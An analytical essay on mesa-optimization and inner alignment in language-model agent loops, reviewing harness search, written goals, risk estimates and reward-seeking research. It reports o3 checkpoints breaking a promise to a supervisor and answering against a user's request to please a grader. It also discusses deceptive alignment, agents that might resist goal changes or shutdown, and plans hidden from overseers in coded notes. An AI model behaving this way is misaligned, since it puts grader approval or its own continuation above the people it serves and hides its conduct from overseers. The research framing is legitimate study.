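However, selection determines only part of the final harness. Choosing the best of the original harness and 15 new versions supplies at most log2(16) = 4 bits of information. Choosing which versions to develop adds more, but most of a new harness comes from the coding agent, which writes each version deliberately after studying what went wrong before. In Lee and colleagues' system, which works similarly, the agent read a median of 82 files per round in the most demanding experiment. When it could see only the code and scores of earlier versions, and not the records of what happened in each run, the median accuracy of its text classifiers fell from 50.0% to 34.6%. This process is more like an engineer designing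 a program than gradient descent adjusting billions of numbers, so "learned" is a less natural word for the result.

### Subgoals and objectives that the system writes

An agent loop's objective can come from a language model instead of a programmer or training. *ForgeTrain* (2026) describes Anthropic's harness for long coding projects, in which the user asks for software and a language model writes a list of features in the first session. Later sessions implement and test those features and leave notes for the sessions that follow.

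A list like this doesn't make the loop a mesa-optimizer on either reading. The first session writes one list instead of trying out many, so it isn't a base optimizer for the later sessions. If the developer trains the model on whether the finished software works, training will also favor ways of writing lists that lead to working software. The loop then counts as a mesa-optimizer on the loose reading, provided it searches, but for the same reason as any other loop with a model trained inside it.

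Hubinger and colleagues discuss a longer chain, in which AI services develop other services. A service in the middle could be a meta-optimizer relative to the one below it and a mesa-optimizer relative to the one above. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a similar structure. It rewrites both the agent that does a task and the agent that proposes improvements. The language model, the evaluation and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing which version to develop stay fixed. In one task, the agent writes a reward function, which is then used to train a simulated four-legged robot by reinforcement learning.

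The system practiced on rewards for walking forward. When it was tested on making a robot raise its body as high as possible, its reward functions almost always produced robots that jumped rather than just stood tall. These reward functions scored 0.372, slightly better than the 0.348 from rewarding height directly. For the robot, the AI-written reward is the base objective, and any objective its network learned would be the mesa-objective. The learned clause does not depend on who writes the base objective, so a robot like this could be a mesa-optimizer even though no person wrote its reward.

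A few systems also revise the objectives by which they judge their own work. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, used language models to search for better methods of solving 3-SAT puzzles. Over several runs the system produced 414 solver designs and 42 objective functions for ranking them. People set the overall research goal and wrote the rule that combines the objectives:

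```
weight of an objective = max( median agreement with the others, 0 ) × 0.9^age
```

Agreement ranges from −1, when two objectives rank the designs in opposite orders, to 1, when they rank them identically. Age is the number of rounds since the system wrote the objective. An objective with a median agreement of 0.6 and an age of three rounds gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.729, or about 0.44, before the program rescales the weights to add up to 1. An objective with negative median agreement gets a weight of zero. Another model can then raise or lower the weights.

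On puzzles with 2,560 variables, the leading design needed less than 1/38 as many steps as a tuned standard solver. But it is unclear whether revising the objectives was the reason. In additional runs, a single fixed objective produced solvers that handled puzzles of up to 2,560 variables in one run but only 640 in another, while the full system reached 1,280. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance.

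Programmers did not directly specify these 42 objectives, so the objectives meet that part of the strict reading. But training did not find them. A language model proposed them, and the voting rule favored those that agreed with one another. Agreement doesn't guarantee performance, and the three physicists acknowledge that a majority of similar but misguided objectives could keep one another dominant. Also, no outer process tried many versions of the whole research system and kept the best. The system therefore fails the learned clause on both readings, even though no person wrote its objective.

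### Selection by copying

People also select among agent loops without any automated search. Many early agents were open source, and programmers copied and modified the ones that worked. Some observers worry that this is a kind of evolution that favors whatever code gets copied, regardless of what each programmer means to choose. A loop whose reports slightly overstate its success might spread faster than one whose reports are accurate, even if nobody wanted that trait.

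There is some support for calling engineers who design a harness by hand a base optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues count the designer of a bottle cap as an optimizer, and evolution as a base optimizer. Lee and colleagues define the best harness with a formula that an automated search tries to solve, and say that engineers and researchers have traditionally done this search by hand.

An optimizer needs a represented objective, and a crowd of programmers doesn't share one. Each programmer has a purpose, but the number of copies of an agent loop is only the result of their separate choices. Evolution, which Hubinger and colleagues offered only as an analogy, also lacks a represented objective. They mostly had in mind a base optimizer that is a straightforward algorithm rather than an intelligent agent that decides to build another, although they thought some of their arguments would still apply.

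A team that repeatedly edits its harness and keeps whatever raises its score on a public leaderboard is doing much the same thing as an automated search, with an equally explicit objective. On TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult computer tasks, nine hand-built harnesses around the same Claude model scored between 58.0% and 81.8%, and several teams were revising theirs to improve their ranking. Lee and colleagues' automated search reached 76.4%, which would have placed second.

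If such a team counts as a base optimizer, though, so does nearly every group of engineers that tests its product. Programmers who write a chess engine by hand also try changes and keep the ones that win more games. Their engine would then meet the learned clause on the loose reading, and the clause would no longer separate learned optimizers from carefully engineered ones.

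## What a written goal changes about inner alignment

In the train example, the traveler wrote the goal "book the cheapest refundable train arriving before noon" after developers had trained the model with a loss or a reward. The goal isn't a mesa-objective, because training did not find it, and it isn't the base objective, because it played no part in setting the weights.

The usual question, whether the mesa-objective agrees with the base objective, therefore doesn't apply to the goal text. But the text has an effect only when a model acts on it, and the model learned to do so in training. The inner-alignment question becomes whether training taught the model to pursue whatever goal people write, or gave it a different disposition that earned the same reward.

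Suppose developers train a model on thousands of travel requests and reward it for choosing the right ticket. Let g be a request, x the list of trains on offer, and R the reward:

```
training selects for:  a high average of R(choice, g, x) over the training examples
users rely on:         a choice that fits g, for a new g and a new x
```

If every training ticket either is fully refundable or gives nothing back, the model earns the same reward whether it takes "refundable" to mean "money back" or "some compensation". As in the maze with red doors, training doesn't distinguish the two readings. They first differ on Plan B, which costs €29 and offers only a voucher.

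Following written goals is also harder in one respect than pursuing a fixed objective, because the model has to cope with new goals as well as new situations. A model trained on requests for cheap or fast trains might handle those requests well anywhere in the world but do badly when someone asks for the slowest train along the coast.

A model that pursues whatever the goal file contains resembles what Hubinger and colleagues call a "corrigibly aligned" mesa-optimizer, one whose objective points to its knowledge of the base objective. They expected such a mesa-optimizer to use more computation than one with the base objective built in, because it has to spend time learning what the base objective is. They also warned that a model can learn about an objective through its input without adopting it. A language model could likewise understand a goal text perfectly and still rank plans by a different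 objective.

### Four gaps between intention and action

Between the traveler's wish and the ticket there are four places where a loop with a scorer can go wrong:

| Gap | How the train loop could fail | What the failure resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to text | The traveler has a meeting at 11:00 but writes "before noon", so the loop books plan A, which arrives at 11:30 | outer misalignment |
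| Text to the scorer's reading | The scorer counts a voucher as a refund and picks plan B | inner misalignment, if the reading came from training |
| Best plan to the plans proposed | The proposer never lists plan A, so the scorer picks plan C for €75 | usually limited ability, but inner misalignment if training taught the proposer to avoid plans like A |
| Chosen plan to execution | The loop chooses plan A but books it for the wrong day | usually an ordinary mistake |

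The first gap, between a user's intentions and the written goal, corresponds only roughly to outer alignment, which compares the designers' intentions with the base objective. The second gap, between the written goal and the model's use of it, corresponds only roughly to inner alignment, which compares two objectives. But the two gaps differ in practice much as outer and inner alignment do. Rewriting the goal can fix the first gap, while the second may remain even when the text is correct.

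The voucher mistake could have several causes. The scorer may lack the information that this railway's vouchers can't be exchanged for cash. It may have that information but interpret "refundable" loosely. Or it may interpret the goal as the traveler meant it and still give the cheapest ticket the highest score, because low prices usually went with high rewards in training. The traveler can test this by adding "a voucher does not count as a refund" to the goal. If the scorer then picks plan A, the cause was probably missing information or an ambiguous word. If it still picks plan B, something other than the text is determining the scores, which is much closer to inner misalignment.

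The proposer can also cause an inner-alignment failure even when the scorer works perfectly. Suppose training has given the proposer a preference for one railway company, and it lists only that company's trains. The scorer then picks the best train from a biased list. To find the problem, the traveler would have to notice which trains were missing, because the goal text and the scores would both look correct.

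Replacing the model scorer with a program nearly eliminates the second gap, because a rule such as "refund must equal the full price in cash" leaves little room for interpretation. But the programmer has to think of everything that matters, so the first gap is likely to grow. The rule would reject a ticket with a €1 cancellation fee, even though the traveler might have been happy with it. A sentence read by a model can be vaguer than a formula and still work if the model fills in the details as the writer would.

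### The case that written goals make agents safer

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that written goals help with both outer and inner alignment. They use "language agent" to mean a loop around a language model that stores its goals, beliefs and plans as sentences. Their main example is the simulated town of generative agents.

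Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini first consider reward misspecification, in which a reward fails to capture what its designers want. In one experiment, researchers wanted an agent to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent learned to flip the red brick over instead. In another, an agent playing a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course. It circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets, and never finished the race. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose giving the agent a written goal, such as "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" or "Try to win the race". A model like GPT-4 can distinguish flipping a brick from stacking it, so it would not plan to flip it.

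The other problem is goal misgeneralization, which they consider similar to inner misalignment. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys in an environment with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to one with few chests and many keys, it collected keys for their own sake. Another agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it tended to choose the gem, although its training hadn't settled whether color or shape mattered. People can tell a language agent whether color or shape matters. It can also work out that extra keys are useless once every chest is open.

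These remedies depend on how developers trained the language model. Nobody has to write a reward for stacking bricks, but developers did use a loss, and usually rewards, to make the model helpful, and those can be misspecified too. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves point out that models trained on human approval tend to tailor their answers to what they expect users to think. They also cite InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to give helpful answers to harmless questions, but which also explained how to steal without getting caught. A loop built around such a model would inherit these tendencies whatever its goal file contained.

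Their argument is strongest for the gap between intention and text, because most people find it much easier to describe a task in English than to write a reward for it. It assumes much of what is in question about the gap between the text and the scorer's reading. To plan well, a model must know that a flipped brick isn't a stacked one, but it also has to use that knowledge when it writes and scores plans. Modern models usually do so on everyday tasks, but that is weaker evidence about other tasks.

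### From 10% to 0.05%

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also estimate how much difference language agents make to the risk of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI they mean an agent that can make and effectively pursue complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. They start from a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith and use four of its propositions, each conditional on AGI and on the ones before it:

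1. It is much harder to build AGI with an acceptably low chance of seeking power than to build equally capable AGI without that property.
2. Some AGI systems meet inputs that cause them to seek power.
3. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity.
4. This counts as an existential catastrophe.

They think language agents make propositions 1 and 3 "very substantially" less likely and proposition 2 "moderately" less likely. In one illustration, these phrases mean dividing by ten and by two. In a milder one, they mean cuts of 50% and 25%:

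```
Carlsmith:     0.4  × 0.65  × 0.4  × 0.95  ≈  0.1      (10%)
large cuts:    0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95  ≈  0.0005   (0.05%)
milder cuts:   0.2  × 0.49  × 0.2  × 0.95  ≈  0.019    (1.9%)
```

The large cuts reduce the risk by a factor of 10 × 2 × 10 = 200, and the milder ones by a factor of about 5. Both sets of cuts are judgments, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer them as illustrations because they find precise probabilities hard to assign. They summarize the reduction as roughly one order of magnitude.

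The estimates also take into account how likely developers are to use language agents, so a tenfold cut requires fairly strong assumptions. Suppose the probability of proposition 1 is zero for language agents and stays at 0.4 for every other kind of AGI. The average falls to 0.04 only if there is a 90% chance that AGI will be a language agent. That figure is more plausible now than it was in 2023, because loops around language models have become much more common.

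A more serious weakness is that all three reductions in probability depend on much the same claim, that language agents pursue their written goals as intended and remain easy to inspect. If that claim is wrong, all three probabilities go back up. If it has a 10% chance of being wrong, and Carlsmith's figure of 10% applies when it is, the overall risk is 0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 1%. That is twenty times the lower estimate of 0.05%.

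### The premises behind the estimate

The argument relies on several premises, some of which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini state only when answering objections:

- Developers can build AGI as a language agent, and are likely to.
- The model interprets written goals with common sense, including in unfamiliar situations.
- Nothing informs the model that its outputs drive an agent, or how that agent works.
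- The model's weights stay fixed while the agent runs.
- People can read whatever the agent stores in its memory.

The last three are their answer to the worry that an advanced model might have goals of its own. In their example, an agent built on a future "GPT-10" is supposed to organize a Valentine's Day party but writes a plan that secretly serves some other goal. They argue that a model that doesn't know it is part of an agent has no reason to mislead anyone and no idea which answers would help it. And since its weights don't change during a run, it could pursue a long-term plan only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could find them.

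The premise that the model doesn't know its role no longer fits many agents. Codex's prompt lists the tools the model can use and describes the computer it is running on, and developers now train coding models inside agent loops. A model could hardly work in such a loop without information about what its outputs do. This removes one reason to think hidden goals would be harmless, but it doesn't show that any model has them, which depends on what models learn in training.

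Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggest that a less advanced model, such as GPT-4, could grade each plan for effectiveness and danger, and the program could block any plan that failed. Or the agent could act only if, say, ten copies of the model all recommended the same plan. This would catch occasional random errors, but the copies have the same weights, so they tend to make the same misreadings. If one copy of the scorer counts vouchers as refunds, the other nine probably will too, while a different model is less likely to make that mistake.

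Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that unfamiliar situations are a problem. In their example, a language agent controls a deep-sea submersible that mines minerals and can't contact its overseers. The agent discovers an unknown form of life that behaves intelligently and that the mining is harming. They see a real danger that the agent would keep mining, which they say one could regard as goal misgeneralization. They add that a human might do the same, and that the agent's plans would probably still be understandable.

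The submersible case also shows that the first two gaps can be hard to separate. One could blame the person for writing "extract minerals" without saying what to do about intelligent life, or the model for not inferring that an exception was needed. No writer can list every exception, so anyone who uses a short written goal relies on the model to infer the rest.

When Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted an earlier version of the paper online, a reader asked what would happen as the world changed and the model lacked concepts it needed. Waiting for people to develop those concepts, write about them and retrain the model might be too slow. The reader also wondered how much of a person's real beliefs and desires text can capture. A human planner can draw on preferences they have never written down, but an agent has only the written version and the model's guesses about the rest.

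### What has to pass through text

The claim that people could find a hidden plan in the agent's memory depends on the minimal loop keeping only text between calls. To pursue a goal over many calls, an agent has to act, observe the results and adjust, so that text has to carry information about the goal, or at least about progress toward it.

This would make some hidden aims visible. Suppose a model wanted to divide the traveler's bookings equally between two railway companies. In later calls, it would need to know how many tickets it had already booked with each company, so the record would have to include that count. Someone who read all the text passed between calls could notice that the agent was keeping a tally nobody had asked for.

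But a preference that works the same way on every call doesn't need to be passed from one call to the next. If training has biased the model toward one company, the weights supply that bias each time, and the agent would keep booking that company's trains without ever writing down a reason. The same is true of the voucher mistake. The record might contain only "plan B: cheapest refundable option, score 9", and the goal text would look correct.

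Text can also carry information that a reader misses. A model might compress its notes into a shorthand that only another call can interpret, and training the whole loop for efficiency could encourage this. A deceptive model could write innocent-looking notes, but later calls would have to recover the hidden meaning without the overseer noticing it. If a single call can carry out a complete plan, such as writing and running a long program, the plan may never need to appear in the record.

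### A learned scorer and clarifying questions

Hubinger and colleagues discussed hand-written search as a safety measure. In one version, the search relies on a model trained directly to predict the base objective, which makes it much like a loop with a model scorer. They saw an advantage in this, since training would reward accurate predictions even if an inaccurate one would have led to a good policy. But they cautioned that the learned model would still be "underdetermined off-distribution", meaning that the training data don't settle what it should predict in new kinds of situations.

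The caution applies to the scorer too. A developer could train it on thousands of tickets labeled by careful readers, and it might learn to judge those tickets almost perfectly. But if none of the tickets involved vouchers, the labels would not determine how it should score plan B.

More search can make such a mistake worse. Suppose a scorer ranks ordinary tickets correctly but always picks a cheap voucher ticket when one is proposed, and each proposed plan has an independent 5% chance of being such a ticket. With four plans, the loop books the wrong ticket 1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 19% of the time. With forty plans, the figure is about 87%. A stronger search finds better plans when the scorer is right, but it also finds more plans that the scorer ranks too highly.

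One response is to have the agent check what the user meant. People debated this in the comments on Thane Ruthenis's *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*. Ruthenis agreed that language models probably contain no hidden schemer, but took this as evidence that they fall short of AGI. One commenter objected that people would build goal-pursuing agents out of language models anyway. Another commenter thought that agents like Auto-GPT might avoid many of the classic problems, because the goal is separate from the rest of the system and the agent can ask about it.

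This defender of Auto-GPT proposed that the agent first write a much more detailed description of the task. The user would edit it until satisfied, and a second model, trained on past descriptions and on complaints about misunderstandings, would check whether the description was clear enough. A skeptic replied that the same problem recurs, because the agent must now aim to find out faithfully what the user wants, and it could misunderstand that too. In the skeptic's view, every such scheme eventually depends on some component that is already robustly aligned.

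The defender answered that a simple loop for asking questions doesn't pursue "faithfulness" regardless of the consequences. It would sometimes stop too early, much as a chatbot sometimes invents a fact, and developers could use the resulting complaints to improve it. The skeptic accepted this for systems that don't have to be safe at superhuman ability, but expected people to give better agents more ambitious tasks, which would make misunderstandings more frequent and more damaging.

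The two positions are compatible when the task is buying a train ticket. Clarification doesn't have to be perfect if the user can correct mistakes and developers can learn from them, but correcting mistakes afterward is little help when one mistake is disastrous. Clarification also works only if it exposes the misunderstanding. If the agent asks, "You want the cheapest refundable ticket, is that right?", the traveler will say yes and still end up with a voucher. Showing the traveler plan B labeled "refund paid as a voucher" would be much more useful, because it reveals how the agent is applying the word "refundable".

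### Instruction-following as the trained disposition

The alignment researcher Seth Herd made a narrower claim than Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. His *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* suggested that goals in English might make parts of alignment easier, but it also listed problems that such goals leave unsolved. People could still choose bad goals, and Herd was alarmed by a suggestion to give agents the top-level goal of reducing suffering. An agent could misinterpret its goal or lose it among subgoals, and any continued learning would change its behavior over time. Training could also create mesa-optimizers inside the language model.

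In a later review of that post, Herd instead said the main advantage was that developers train language models to follow instructions as intended, and that the code around the model can strengthen this tendency. This claim is about the disposition that training produces, so it addresses inner alignment more directly than the readability of the goal file does. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, he had already proposed making "do what I mean and check" the central goal of an AGI. The agent would then help its users notice and correct its mistakes, and nobody would have to specify human values precisely in advance.

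In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd still considered this approach easier than training a system to have human values, but harder than he had previously thought. One reason is that developers train models for about four things at once: predicting text, following instructions, refusing harmful requests and solving hard problems. A model trained for all four might do something other than follow its instructions at a critical moment.

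Herd also pointed out that following the current instruction is different from accepting the next one. Suppose the agent is about to book plan A when the traveler changes "cheapest" to "earliest". If the model is committed to finishing its current task, the change is an obstacle that a capable agent would have a reason to prevent. In the minimal loop it could do little, because the code controls what goes into the prompt. A coding agent with permission to edit files might be able to change its own goal file or stop the program from rereading it.

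As a tentative fix, Herd suggests ranking the instructions so that accepting future ones comes before completing the current one. But an agent that has been switched off can't accept future instructions, so it might resist shutdown. A command to shut down would therefore have to rank higher still. Herd is uncomfortable with how much this resembles a clumsy hack, although he notes that current models already handle several ranked goals fairly well.

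*LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, from September 2025, suggests that a capable agent might question why it follows users' requests at all. An agent that breaks a task into parts often has to ask why it is doing something. For example, it might be sorting product reviews to judge a product, because the user requested it. Only "some sort of tag or status" marks the user's request as the place to stop asking, and a capable agent might continue past it.

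Herd thought the agent might conclude that following instructions is its goal, or it might reinterpret what being helpful means. He considered the outcome very hard to predict and had found no experiments that tested it directly. The agent could reach either conclusion without any change to the goal file.

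## Aims the model may have learned in training

A language model can pursue something other than the goal in the file it reads, even if the file stays the same. If the model learned its own aim in training and searches for ways to achieve it, the model is a mesa-optimizer, whether or not the loop around it is one. How likely this is depends on whether training favors search inside the model when ordinary code could search instead, and on which aims earn a high reward.

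### Built-in search and learned search

The toy model that Hubinger and colleagues use to explain why training might produce search also gives a preferred amount of it:

```
x* = argmax over x of  (P − f(x))/N + x,    with f(x) no greater than P
```

As before, training has P bits to spend across N kinds of situation, and f(x) of them go into building a model that can apply x bits of search. x* is the value of x that gives the most optimization per situation. Suppose P = 100, N = 10 and f(x) = x²:

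| x | Bits per situation from learned habits | Bits from search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 2 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 3.6 | 8 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The best value is x* = 5. With this f, x* equals N/2 until N reaches 20, when all 100 bits go into building a model that searches. With only two kinds of situation, x* is 1.

Suppose a programmer adds h bits of search to the loop. Picking the best of four equally likely plans gives h = 2. The total becomes (100 − x²)/10 + x + 2, so every row of the table rises by 2 and the best value of x is still 5. The formula alone therefore doesn't imply Hubinger and colleagues' suggestion that hard-coded search might make learned search less beneficial, because less of it would be needed.

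It does follow if the task requires a fixed level of performance and exceeding it gains nothing. Suppose 12 bits per situation are enough. Without built-in search, the model needs an x of at least 5 − √5, or about 2.8. With h = 2, habits can supply the other 10 bits and x can be 0. Larger values of x would work too, so training must also slightly favor models that compute less. Hubinger and colleagues expected a penalty on computing time to discourage learned search in this way. They expected a penalty on the model's description length to encourage it, since a search procedure can compactly replace a long list of habits.

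Another possible assumption is that the two searches overlap. If the network has already compared the same four plans, a scorer that ranks them again adds nothing. If the overlap is complete, only the larger of x and h counts. A model with no search of its own then gets 10 + h bits, and one with x = 5 still gets 12.5. Learned search is half a bit ahead when the scorer chooses from four plans (h = 2), but half a bit behind when it chooses from eight (h = 3).

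For many loops, none of this matters, because the programmer adds the search to an already trained model. It could matter when developers train a model inside the loop, but the coding harnesses they commonly use for this are closer to ReAct, where the code never compares plans and h is 0. Any benefit from comparing plans must then come from the model.

The loop's memory may encourage learned search. Hubinger and colleagues argued that a model which can save and recall information has more time to complete complex calculations. In 2019, they gave the extreme case of a network that keeps information from one episode to the next, which they called "completely hypothetical". An agent that reads its notes from last week does something similar with text files.

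### Evidence of search inside networks

Small networks can learn an optimization algorithm that no programmer wrote. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to continue sequences of numbers. Each sequence followed its own linear rule, which the network had to infer from the earlier items. The researchers found that layers in the trained networks set up a regression problem from those items and then reduced the error by something close to gradient descent.

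A simple case is the sequence 1, 3, 9, where each number is the previous one multiplied by an unknown w. Starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.05, gradient descent gives:

```
error(w) = ½ · [ (3 − 1·w)² + (9 − 3·w)² ]
w:  0  →  1.5  →  2.25  →  2.625  →  ...  →  3
```

As w approaches 3, the prediction for the next number approaches 27. The changing estimate exists only in the network's activations, while the parameters stay fixed.

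These networks arguably meet the search and learned clauses, because they improve a candidate answer step by step and training found the procedure. The objective clause is harder to meet, because the squared error is implicit in the arithmetic of the layers and nothing inside the network corresponds to a goal that someone could replace. A different prompt supplies different numbers, but the network still minimizes squared error, and making it minimize the largest error instead would take retraining. The networks also search over rules for predicting numbers, not over actions, which makes them very different from the agent that Hubinger and colleagues feared.

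A network trained to play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban comes closer to being a mesa-optimizer. Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found that the network represented where the agent would later move and push boxes. When they altered those representations, the agent's behavior changed accordingly. They concluded that the agent built and revised plans by something like a search forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The designers had not programmed a planner, though they had chosen a recurrent architecture that suits repeated computation.

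The evidence is thinner for language models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al. at Anthropic, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model had "rabbit" and "habit" active as possible rhymes before it wrote the first word of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a line ending in "habit". So the model planned the line by choosing a final word in advance, from at least two candidates, and writing toward it. It's less clear that the model scored the candidates against an objective, since "rabbit" may simply have been the stronger association.

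Arghal and colleagues decoded plans from a grid-walking model, but finding search inside a network doesn't settle which objective the search serves. The evidence of search is much better in what models write and do over a long session, where they try changes and keep the ones that help, but that kind of search usually serves the goal in the prompt.

### Two reasons for following the text

A model might follow a written goal because training taught it to want whatever the text asks for. The text is then a pointer to what the model wants. Or the model might follow the text because doing so helps it get something else it wants. Hubinger and colleagues call this instrumental alignment and give the example of a robot that tries to maximize the dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to get dust is to clean the floor, so the robot earns a good score. When it later finds a potted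 plant, it vacuums up the soil to get more dust.

Deceptive alignment is a more worrying version in which the model understands the base objective and pursues it only to get through training. Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for it. The model must have an objective that extends beyond the next update to its parameters, understand that training is selecting it by some criterion, and expect the threat of modification to end eventually. The dust robot doesn't need to meet any of these conditions, or even know that training exists.

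Between the pointer and full deception is a model that tries to please its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Suppose developers train the train-booking model with a grader that mistakenly accepts vouchers as refunds:

| Why the model follows the goal text | "Cheapest" becomes "earliest" | It learns that the grader accepts vouchers | It believes nobody will check |
|---|---|---|---|
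| The text is a pointer to what it wants | switches from plan A to plan C | still picks A | still picks A |
| It wants the grader's approval | probably switches to C | picks the voucher ticket, plan B | hard to predict |
| It complies to protect another aim | probably switches to C | picks B | may pursue the other aim |

Editing the goal text doesn't distinguish a model that aims to follow the text from one that aims to please the grader, because graders normally reward a model for following the new text. The edit can show that the text controls the model's choice, but not why. To investigate why, an experimenter has to vary what the model believes about the grader or about oversight. Even then, a change in behavior would show only that the model is sensitive to those beliefs, not that the network searches for ways to please the grader, as a mesa-optimizer would.

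### An experiment on beliefs about the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) varied such beliefs directly. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has some internal representation of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what will earn a high score. To change those beliefs, they trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, written as if certain facts were true. They did not simply describe the grader in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the description or recognize a test.

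In an early version, the documents described only one authority, and the results were ambiguous because a model that learns its grader likes a certain coding style may adopt it either to please the grader or because it infers that users like it too. One model, deliberately trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a particular style. It concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style.

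The final version puts two authorities in conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style f and users prefer the alternative. Another copy learns the reverse. The difference in behavior is the measurement:

```
gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f and users do not
    − rate of f when users prefer f and the grader does not
```

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap of about zero, and one that served users would have a negative gap. Højmark and colleagues mostly report differences in log-odds, because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to change. They also checked the method on three models they had trained, each to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

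They then applied it to checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The most striking test was about honesty. The model had promised its supervisor something and could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. The documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that preferred honesty, or the other way round:

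| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by nearly 70. The choice was often explicit in the model's written reasoning.

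The trend also appeared in questions unrelated to honesty. Højmark and colleagues measured preferences about three matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of coding tasks. The average gap in favor of the grader rose during training. The gap between pairs of authorities that did not include the grader, such as users and European law, changed much less. This suggests that the later checkpoints had become more sensitive to graders in particular, not just better at absorbing documents.

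Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behavior toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version that had learned to exploit flaws in tests shifted by 86.

One example shows how this could override a written goal. A user asked an o3 checkpoint for an odd number, but metadata revealed that a grader rewarded even ones. The model deliberately gave an even number. Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often this happens. In their broader tests of reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

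These results have important limits. The o3 checkpoints are not the model that OpenAI released, and o3 is now old. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its original level, probably because so much text about honesty primed the model to be honest. A model may also be reward-seeking on coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That doesn't contradict the o3 result, but it is good evidence that such training doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

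Models don't always mention the grader in their reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that steering the activations against the model's representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone could give, because it shows the representation affected the model's behavior.

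### Why training might favor reward-seeking

A trait can spread in training without anybody rewarding it, as long as it tends to accompany success. Biologists describe this with the Price equation, which separates the effect of selection from changes in the trait itself:

```
change in average trait = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward  +  transmission
```

Suppose a model thinks about its grader in half of its attempts, and succeeds in 80% of those and 60% of the others. If a training step copies attempts in proportion to their reward, the share in which the model thinks about its grader rises from 50% to 0.4/0.7, or about 57%. The Price equation gives the same increase, which is the covariance between thinking about the grader and reward (0.05) divided by the average reward (0.7). The transmission term is zero because the copies are exact.

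*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on features inside a language model as the model learned to solve school mathematics problems through reinforcement learning. The equation described the changes in these features accurately. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of its change, though the size and course of the change varied. The experiment held the features' definitions fixed and lasted only 20 training steps, so it tested the mechanism, not whether large models acquire aims this way.

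Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that requires no extra reasoning about how to serve some further end. The goal also applies to every task that has a grader. Repairing software and booking trains require different skills, but thinking about what the grader will check can help with both.

*Physics of RL*, a post that offers a toy mathematical model of this process, concludes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the toy model, each attempt either includes reasoning about reward or does not. Both approaches improve with practice and can eventually reach a perfect score, and what the AI learns in one environment partly transfers to others. The conclusion assumes that reward-seeking improves skill on average and transfers at least as well as ordinary skills do. Even if reward-seeking starts with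 an advantage, training in a single environment can still favor the ordinary skill if that skill improves fast enough.

A simplified calculation shows why variety matters even when the amount of training is fixed. Suppose the model starts out reasoning about reward in one attempt in a thousand, which is a log-odds of −6.9. Each update adds 0.1 to the log-odds in that environment and 0.004 in every other one. After 20 updates in an environment, the model does equally well there without such reasoning, so further practice there adds nothing. With 2,000 updates altogether:

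```
one environment:    −6.9 + 20 × 0.1                    = −4.9   (about 0.7%)
100 environments:   −6.9 + 20 × 0.1 + 1,980 × 0.004    ≈ +3.0   (about 95%)
```

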